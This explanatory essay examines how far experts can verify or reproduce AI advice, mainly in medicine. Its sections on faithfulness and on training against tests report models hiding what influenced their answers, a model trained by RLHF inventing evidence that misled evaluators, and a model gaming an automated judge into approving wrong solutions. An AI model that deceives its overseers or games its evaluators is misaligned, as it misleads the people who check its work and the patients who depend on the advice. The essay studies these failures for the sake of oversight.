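The best explanations were on average 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's edited reasoning, often because the teacher added a way to verify the result or a second approach. The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, but its explanations also helped a student with 32 billion, whose average score rose from 53.2% to 73.2%. Explaining well therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from solving, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add an explainer to a stronger system.

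This method is close to guided reconstruction, because the student has to reach the answer from the explanation and $K$ penalizes the teacher for giving the answer away. It is stricter in that every step has to look plausible to a student who doesn't know where the argument is going. An explanation of Claude's chains of transformations in the Riemann proof would probably score badly on $K$ even if every transformation were valid.

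The student never has to decide whether the solution is right. Cetin and colleagues gave the teacher only correct solutions, and a teacher given a wrong one would presumably try to make it seem natural too. The training has no equivalent of the deceptive prover, so it encourages something like completeness but not soundness. For professional advice, a developer would need to add a verifier, or a doctor who is good at rejecting wrong advice.

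A listener can help to expose bad explanations, though. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer and gives its reasons. A second model, the listener, reads the reasons without the final answer and makes its own prediction. The first model was much less accurate when the two disagreed, so disagreement could be a useful warning even when nobody knows the correct answer.

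### When nobody has the correct answers

The verifiers learned from solutions that the researchers could mark right or wrong, and the teacher needed a correct solution for every problem. For advice that goes beyond what experts know, there may be no known correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write legibly on problems with known answers and continue to do so on others. This is possible, but they trained on only one set of school problems and didn't test it.

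*DE-Venus* (2026) describes one substitute, a vote in which a model answers the same question many times and training treats the most common answer as correct. If 12 of 20 answers give a dose of 5 mg, training rewards the model for saying 5 mg. Like imitating experts, this method reinforces shared mistakes.

Another substitute is agreement between different models. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a speaker model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and asked three listener models to finish it. The speaker earned a point each time a listener reached the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Transfer utility measures something similar, but here the listeners were about as capable as the speaker.

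The method made the speaker somewhat more likely to disclose what influenced its answers. In one test, the researchers added a hint such as "I think the answer is A" to a question. When the hint changed the answer of a speaker based on the model Qwen3, the speaker disclosed this about 66% of the time before training and 70% afterwards. Its reasoning also became slightly easier to follow, as judged by another model rather than by people.

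But without correct answers to train on, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for a second model, Phi-4. Rewarding agreement and correctness together didn't work well because the two goals interfered with each other. Sivakumaran and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by training separately on the correct final answers, without changing how the speaker learned to reason. Both models were then slightly more accurate than before any training, but this step again requires an answer key.

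Weaker models can also act as critics. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model improves by learning from a weak model's criticism of its answers. The researchers consider criticizing an answer easier than labeling or judging it, but they still had to filter out unhelpful comments. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to predict when a weak teacher is right, which would help with the filtering. The method learns from labeled examples, so it can't be used where there are no correct answers to learn from.

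### Specialists who can only rule things out

Experts may be able to rule out a wrong answer even when none of them knows the right one. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

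Suppose each case has $K$ possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. For every case, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the diagnosis is in that specialist's field. A yes gives them the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. They then count how often the AI avoided the ruled-out option in the cases with a no.

Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy and $q$ the share of these cases in which it avoided the ruled-out option. A correct AI answer always avoids it. A wrong answer hits it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. Therefore

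$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four possible diagnoses, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$, and nobody has to know the right diagnosis in any of these cases to calculate it.

The estimate requires more data than an ordinary test. To be as precise as $n$ correct answers, it needs

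$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

rejections. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example. But Yin and colleagues also tested a model that had to match Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. There, each correct answer is worth about 71 rejections. Mistakes by the specialists grow in the same way. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in $q$ shifts the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

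The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, without real specialists. The experiments therefore confirm the statistics, but they don't show that cardiologists would be as reliable as the method assumes. Even a patient whose illness involves both the heart and the lungs would complicate the question.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to improve AI systems. A program searched through ways of organizing a language model's work and kept those with the best estimated accuracy. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. The search didn't train the language model or make its explanations clearer.

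Specialists' rejections might be usable in a prover-verifier game, but the verifier has to learn which individual solutions are right, and the method estimates only an average. In the example with four diagnoses, one rejection per case would expose a third of the AI's wrong answers. Of the answers not rejected, 78% would be correct, so a verifier that treated all of them as correct would learn to accept many mistakes. Asking more specialists about each case would help, as long as the options include the right diagnosis. A list of options may not include a new discovery, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit open-ended questions that nobody can make multiple-choice.

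## Testing whether advice can be reproduced

Rewarding a model for clear explanations doesn't show that doctors can follow its advice, let alone that they could have reached it on their own. Testing this requires giving experts the same cases and controlling what each of them sees. No published study seems to have done this in full for professional advice, so the trial described here is hypothetical.

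### A blinded trial

Suppose a cancer adviser once recommended drug A for a patient, and later evidence showed it was the right choice. The organizers randomly assign oncologists to four groups. Each oncologist gets the patient's record as it stood at the time, the same reference works, and 15 minutes to write down a treatment.

| Group | What they receive besides the record | What their answers measure |
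|---|---|---|
| Case only | Nothing | How often experts reach drug A alone |
| Basis only | The evidence the adviser cites, without its conclusion | How often the evidence leads experts to drug A |
| Full advice | Drug A and the adviser's stated basis | How often experts accept correct advice |
| False advice | A plausible but wrong drug, with an equally polished basis | How often experts accept wrong advice |

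Oncologists who receive advice don't know whether it is the real recommendation, and the people who score the answers don't know who received what.

Suppose 2% of the case-only group choose drug A, and 60% of the basis-only group do. The recommendation then fails the strict rule but does well on guided reconstruction, because the evidence persuades most experts without the adviser's authority. If 60% of both groups choose drug A, the cited evidence adds nothing.

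Suppose 95% of the full-advice group accept drug A. The extra 35 percentage points could come from experts who recognize a good answer they couldn't have found, or from experts who defer to the AI. If only 10% of the false-advice group accept the wrong drug, recognition is the more likely explanation. If 60% accept it, deference probably accounts for much of the agreement. The trial still needs the full-advice group, because an oncologist who distrusts all AI would reject the false advice just as an oncologist who spotted the error would.

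The false advice is the hardest part to prepare. If a person writes the basis for the wrong drug, experts may notice the difference in style, so the adviser itself should argue for that drug, like the deceptive prover in a prover-verifier game. In the basis-only group, the title of a cited paper may name the drug. To check for this, the organizers can show the cited evidence to a few oncologists without the patient's record. If they still name drug A, the basis reveals the answer.

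Doctors who know that some of the advice is false will also be more suspicious than doctors who have used the adviser happily for a year, so the trial will probably understate how often doctors accept its mistakes at work.

A written case can also make experts look less capable than they are. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) describes a statistical test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. It checks whether experts can distinguish between cases for which the algorithm has identical data. The paper applies the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score modestly outperformed the doctors, yet the doctors reliably distinguished between patients with the same score. They may have noticed something in conversation or at the bedside. A trial that uses only written cases leaves out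 that information, so it may wrongly suggest that experts could not have reached advice that they would have reached in the clinic.

### How many experts it takes

If the true reproduction rate is 10%, the chance that 29 independent experts all miss drug A is

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

If 10% of experts would name drug A, the chance that all 29 experts in the trial fail to name it is below 5%. So if all 29 fail, the trial rules out a rate of 10% or more at the 95% level. With 28 experts the chance is 5.2%, which is just too high. If one expert does name drug A, the organizers need 46 experts in total to rule out the same rate.

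Showing that advice passes is harder. At least seven of the 29 must name drug A before the organizers can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the true rate is above 10%. Any number from one to six is inconclusive, so a regulator has to decide whether developers must prove that their advice passes or the regulator must prove that it fails. Under the first rule, advice to use a drug that 15% of oncologists would choose will be rejected about 87% of the time. Under the second, advice to use a drug that only 5% would choose will be accepted about 77% of the time.

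If each oncologist in four groups of 29 spends 15 minutes on a case, testing one recommendation takes 29 hours of expert time. If an hour costs $200, that is $5,800 per recommendation, or $580,000 for 100. An oncologist can take part in many cases but can't serve in two groups for the same case, because someone who has seen the advice can't then answer without knowing it.

A design that needs fewer answers gives each case to just two experts. In Microsoft's October 2026 study in Science, physicians with reference materials averaged 36% on the hard cases, but the average doesn't show whether they all solved the same ones. Testing pairs would show this, because both physicians would solve about 13% of cases ($0.36^2$) if every case is one that 36% of physicians solve, but 36% of cases if all physicians solve the same ones. A hundred cases would take only 200 answers, though two experts are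 too few to show whether any particular recommendation passes.

### When two recommendations count as the same

The result also depends on what the organizers count as a match. Suppose 12 of the 29 oncologists name the right class of drug, four name the right drug, and one names the right drug at the right dose. The reproduction rate is then 41%, 14% or 3%. The organizers should therefore set the matching rule before they see any answers. A sensible rule might ignore differences that wouldn't matter to the patient, but doctors can disagree about which differences matter.

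Stricter matching also makes scoring less reliable. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of real and simulated students. They counted a mistake as reproduced only if the kind of knowledge involved, the stage at which the student went wrong, and the cause all matched. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, human annotators scored 0.84 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.66 on the cause of a mistake.

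When experts disagree, a low reproduction rate doesn't necessarily mean that the advice is new to them. They may all have thought of drug A and preferred something else. The organizers could ask each oncologist to list every treatment they consider acceptable as well as their first choice. A drug that 5% choose and 70% list is a minority preference, while one that nobody lists is probably either a new idea or a bad one.

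### Transfer utility

Because trials with people are slow and expensive, researchers have looked for an automated substitute. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes *transfer utility*, which measures how well a weaker model can finish a problem when it sees only part of a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models, each of which worked on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admissions tests.

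The procedure cuts a trace into sentences and gives a weak model the problem with the first few sentences, then with progressively more. Each time, the weak model has to continue to an answer. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of problems it gets right after seeing the first $x$ percent of the trace. The main score averages this over the 50 values $X = \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}$:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x).$$

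If the weak model always fails until it has seen 62% of the reasoning and always succeeds from then on, the score is 20/50, or 0.4.

A model could score well by stating the answer in its first sentence, so Roytburg and colleagues add another measure. Let $f(x)$ be the share of problems that the weak model first gets right at $x$ percent, leaving out those it never solves. Then

$$U_2 = -\frac{1}{\log|X|}\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\log f(x).$$

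This measure is 0 if every first success comes at the same point and 1 if first successes are spread evenly along the trace. The researchers also recalculated the main score using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appears, and the models' ranking stayed similar.

The paper's abstract reports that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. The full ranking is more mixed:

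| Model | Accuracy | Rank on $U_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The two most accurate models do badly on transfer utility, but the third and fourth most accurate rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The overall ranks in the table give only about −0.17, so the reported figure presumably comes from treating the three sets of problems separately. With 12 models, a correlation of −0.17 could easily be due to chance. Accurate models can evidently produce reasoning that a weaker model can use. Length seems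 to matter more than accuracy, since longer traces tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68).

The researchers then tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can monitor complete traces by judging whether they are right or wrong. In mathematics, it did. They inserted errors into some traces and measured the monitor's precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong. Across the models, precision correlated with transfer utility at 0.90, and at 0.84 after they controlled for length. For natural errors, the correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.48 after they controlled for length.

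On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility predicted fewer false alarms but did not predict how many errors the monitor caught. On the science questions, it predicted neither once the researchers controlled for length. They think the weak models lacked the facts to check those answers, however clearly a trace set out the steps. This is discouraging for medicine, where a reader often has to know whether a claim about a drug is true.

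Transfer utility resembles the basis-only group, with a small language model in place of the oncologist and part of the reasoning in place of the evidence. The researchers calculated it only from correct traces, so it has no equivalent of the false-advice group. They also used only problems that all 12 models had solved, which excludes the hard ones where a reproducibility requirement would matter most. No people took part, and the researchers note that human readers may find different traces legible.

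### Stated reasons and real causes

None of these tests establishes whether the stated basis led the model to its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the real causes of the answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues ran the usual experiment, which adds a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

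Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for instance with a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning mentioned the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The choice of judge also matters, since classifying the same cases another way raised the average to 83%.

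Many of these models write private reasoning before the answer that users see. By a rough count of keywords, the private reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the visible answer only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A doctor who reads only the visible answer could therefore miss an influence that the private reasoning mentioned.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short account omits most of what happened inside the model, and when they allowed models to generate more text, mentions of hints rose to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is fair, but it is less reassuring to a reader who needed to know about the hint.

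An unfaithful explanation, such as the guideline cited for drug A, can pass guided reconstruction because the expert checks only whether the stated basis supports the recommendation. Some fail because the written steps don't lead to the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still give the right answer, so anyone who follows the steps reaches a different answer. Unfaithful explanations pass when the written argument is sound but had little to do with the model's answer. For example, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and then verifying the guess, which a test that scores only final answers can't distinguish from a derivation.

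An unfaithful explanation may not matter much for a single recommendation. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, although models' certainty tended to be lower when their answers depended on something other than the steps meant to support them. Unfaithfulness matters more when a doctor uses the explanation to predict what the AI will recommend for the next patient.

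Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure exactly this. They show a second model one question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. If its accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the normalized gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations are informative on average. But for each of the 18 models, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

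One of these misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The first explanation would pass guided reconstruction, because anyone could have followed the stated principle to the decision and agreed with it, even though it gave the wrong idea of how the model decides.

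An auditor can look for such cases by changing one fact at a time. If a model recommends drug A more often to rich patients, the auditor can change a patient's address, leave the medical facts alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated investigations of this kind for about $1 to $2 each. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misread what a short piece of code does. After the researchers renamed two parameters whose names had suggested a range, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal activity helped a second model predict the effects of such edits better than the transcript alone.

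### Training against the test

A test becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it. A model rewarded for passing the case-only test could learn to repeat the most popular treatment. A model rewarded for results in the basis-only group could hide the conclusion in the evidence, much as the teacher model learned to repeat the solution when there was no penalty for unnatural explanations.

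*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect on human readers. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, rewarding it with a score that imitated human judgments. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. The training barely improved correctness, but on questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 65% of the trained model's answers, compared with 41% of the earlier model's. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

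In a pilot for the programming version, student evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the students' own tests, and the students' rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

Automated judges can also be fooled. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy an evaluator model. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the evaluator to approve incorrect solutions. Including known correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse, so this approach may help wherever a few correct answers are available.

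Training on tests of faithfulness has produced real but narrow gains. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answers to altered versions of the question. This improved the detection of planted hints by 35 points. When the questions were altered in more varied ways, predictions improved by only 2 points, and the training didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A regulator who tested only with the familiar hints would greatly overestimate the improvement. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models wrote shorter explanations after training, especially when they reported no influence, apparently because saying less reduced the risk of a false claim.

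Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained models on something very close to transfer utility. They cut off a model's reasoning after 30–90% of its length and rewarded the model if a weaker one could finish correctly. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 scored 77.0% with this method, against 76.2% with ordinary training, and Llama 3.1 scored 45.0% against 50.0%. The reward required correct answers, which presumably helped to prevent a collapse. The reasoning also became easier for a weaker model to continue, but the researchers tested this only with the weaker model used in training. A developer would need to keep some readers out of training entirely to learn whether others benefit.

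### Simulated experts

Language models are bad at simulating the gaps in real oncologists' knowledge, which the case-only group requires. This makes it hard for a developer to save the $5,800 by asking a model to play the 29 oncologists.

The best evidence comes from *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026), which examined teachers' practice conversations with simulated pupils who had assigned misconceptions. The pupils broke character mostly by showing more knowledge than their roles allowed. The researchers then recreated some of these failures from a third-grade subtraction exercise. The original model failed again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70–90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. More capable models generally did better, but telling a model to reason harder didn't reliably help. A simulated oncologist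 with the same flaw would reach advice that real oncologists could not, so the advice would wrongly pass the strict rule.

Role-playing can also produce students who are too weak. Jiang and colleagues found that simulated students scored about 82% on a Brazilian science exam where real students averaged 39%, but only about 50% on a set of mathematics problems where real students averaged 83%. They got much closer by asking the model to predict what a particular student would do from that student's earlier answers, which gave a predicted average of 38% on the Brazilian exam. The model can then use all its information, including the right answer, to predict where the student will go wrong. A developer could similarly predict an oncologist's choices from past prescriptions, as Maia predicts chess moves, but past prescriptions are a weak guide to a kind of case that no oncologist has seen.

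Simulated experts also agree with each other too much. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues surveyed six cybersecurity professionals and asked six language models to answer as people with the same backgrounds. The models' answers varied less than the professionals' and clustered around the middle of the scale. Six people is a small sample, but such agreement would be a serious problem for the trial, because $0.9^{29}$ assumes 29 independent attempts. If a fifth of real oncologists would choose drug C but every simulated one gives the majority answer, none of the 29 attempts produces drug C, and it wrongly fails.

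Models seem better at judging answers than at simulating someone who doesn't know them. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that AI judges ranked five AI-written risk assessments in largely the same order as 26 payment-industry professionals did. When Jiang and colleagues had a model label students' mistakes, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another. A model could therefore help decide whether two treatment plans match. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend piloting surveys with simulated respondents, and the organizers of a trial could use simulated respondents in the same way to find confusing case descriptions before real oncologists spend time on them.

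## Whether experts rebuild the reasoning in practice

Guided reconstruction and checking protect patients only if doctors do them, and experiments suggest that doctors often don't. Doctors at work also have less time to think about advice than those in a blinded trial, and they risk a lawsuit if they wrongly overrule an AI.

### Following wrong advice

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI is wrong when their own patients' results contradict it. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups: 70% of patients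 recovered with it and 20% without it.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians' choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

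In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether they took it or not, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest.

Some trust in the labels was reasonable. In the first experiment, a physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other would, about half the time, see recovery rates differ by more than 10 percentage points by chance. But chance can't explain why 118 physicians, on average, rated a useless drug so highly. Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training didn't seem to help much.

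The task was artificial. The physicians had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think most of them probably assumed it had, and that they might have paid more attention to the results if the AI had been labeled experimental.

A trial with more realistic cases gave similar results. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a 2026 review by the physician Sam Ashoo, cites *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician,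 about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations.

Physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group's accuracy on the other three was about 29 points lower, or roughly 62%. So these physicians still got most of the flawed cases right, but their training and the other reference materials did not fully protect them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

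Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, found only one randomized trial that compared doctors with and without a language model on open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

One explanation, from Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, is that an algorithm can only outperform doctors by disagreeing with them, but doctors don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe. This is a problem for guided reconstruction. Doctors can easily rebuild advice they already agree with, but it changes nothing for the patient. Surprising advice could help the most, but doctors are also most likely to reject it when it's good, or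 accept it when it's bad, without working through it.

### When explanations help

In 2023 the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the user verify the answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. If a program draws a box around a suspicious spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot and judge it. A list of the five factors behind a patient's risk score may accurately describe how the program calculated it, but the doctor still can't tell whether this patient will fall ill. Fok and Weld thought that most tasks are more like predicting that risk, whatever method of explanation a developer chooses.

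The trials that Sánchez reviewed mostly fit this argument. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a colonoscopy trial, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In both trials the doctor could look at the image. In the GPT-4 trial, where physicians had to weigh a whole case, there was no clear gain. These trials differ in many other ways, though, and being able to look at the image isn't always enough to catch the AI's mistakes. In a mammography experiment Sánchez describes, radiologists could see the image but still became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

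Experiments that vary the explanation have had mixed results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using written advice, and some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where to look. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are too close to show convincingly that radiologists, the experts in this task, benefit less. The bigger limitation is that all the advice was correct, so the marks could only lead physicians toward the right answer.

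Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both correct and misleading explanations in a randomized trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students were novices, so experienced doctors might do better. If experts responded the same way, though, adding explanations to a system that is sometimes wrong would do more harm than good.

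In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and providing an explanation made no significant difference. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, apparently because they could judge when to trust it, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

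These results are discouraging for superhuman advice. An expert who must approve every recommendation will probably reject some good ones, so a hospital that requires experts to reconstruct the reasoning should expect to lose part of the AI's advantage, even if the explanations are good. However, most of the experiments used ordinary tasks and older systems, and few gave people the time or sources they would need to rebuild an argument properly.

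### Losing the skill that reconstruction needs

A doctor who relies on AI every day may gradually get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish medical centers that had begun using AI in colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

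The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). But the researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the periods, such as which patients were examined without AI. They adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out every such difference. The study also involved only one AI system, according to The Decoder.

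A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
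|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with fewer than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Most of the gain that seemed to remain afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations, since some did only a few in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

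The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before AI. The corresponding figure for polyps among the experienced Norwegians was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, unadjusted for differences between patients. This makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. And since AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, they may have had little reason to depend on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, also describes the evidence on AI in colonoscopy as reassuring. Whether AI erodes doctors' skills is still an open question.

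If it does, the reproducibility requirement has a problem, because it measures advice against what experts can do. Suppose 12% of doctors would notice a certain faint lesion without help. With a threshold of $p = 0.1$, the strict rule lets an AI point it out. If doctors then lose about a fifth of their ability to find lesions, as the Polish figures suggest, the share drops to about 9.5% and the rule forbids the AI from mentioning the lesion, even though the doctors now need the help more.

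The strict rule caps harm at a multiple of the harm experts would cause on their own, so the cap also rises as the experts get worse. Under guided reconstruction, doctors who have lost skill accept bad advice they would once have rejected.

A regulator could fix the standard at what doctors could do in a given year, such as 2025. That would stop the decline in doctors' skills from changing the rule, but after a decade there might be few doctors left who met the standard, and nobody could test new advice against them. Doctors could also practice regularly without AI, as experts cited by The Decoder recommend. If a hospital switched off the AI for one randomly chosen patient in twenty, its doctors would stay in practice and the hospital would learn how well they do alone. But if AI raised detection as much as in the colonoscopy trial, about 14 more of every 100 patients examined without it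 would leave with an undetected adenoma.

### Too little time and the wrong incentives

Even skilled doctors may not have time to rebuild an AI's argument. Ashoo divides the work into three steps. The first, confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, is easy. The second, checking that the AI has interpreted them correctly, takes a lot of time. The third, checking that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient, can mean repeating the whole analysis, and Ashoo asks why a doctor would use an AI at all.

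Rebuilding the AI's reasoning can save a doctor time only when the AI has found something the doctor would otherwise have had to search for, because finding two relevant papers among a thousand is much harder than reading them. If the AI recommends a common drug based on twelve familiar studies, rebuilding the argument may take longer than deciding without the AI. The FDA accepts a version of this point by not treating software for urgent decisions as reviewable.

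Experts spend the most time on AI advice when they disagree with it. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that experts spend considerable time reconciling contradictory advice with their own judgment, and that this has led some organizations to stop using AI advice. The paper compares this to having two radiologists read every scan, which improves accuracy but never became common in the United States because of the cost.

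The law may give doctors a further reason to go along with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes what happened when the researchers varied the role of AI in the brain case:

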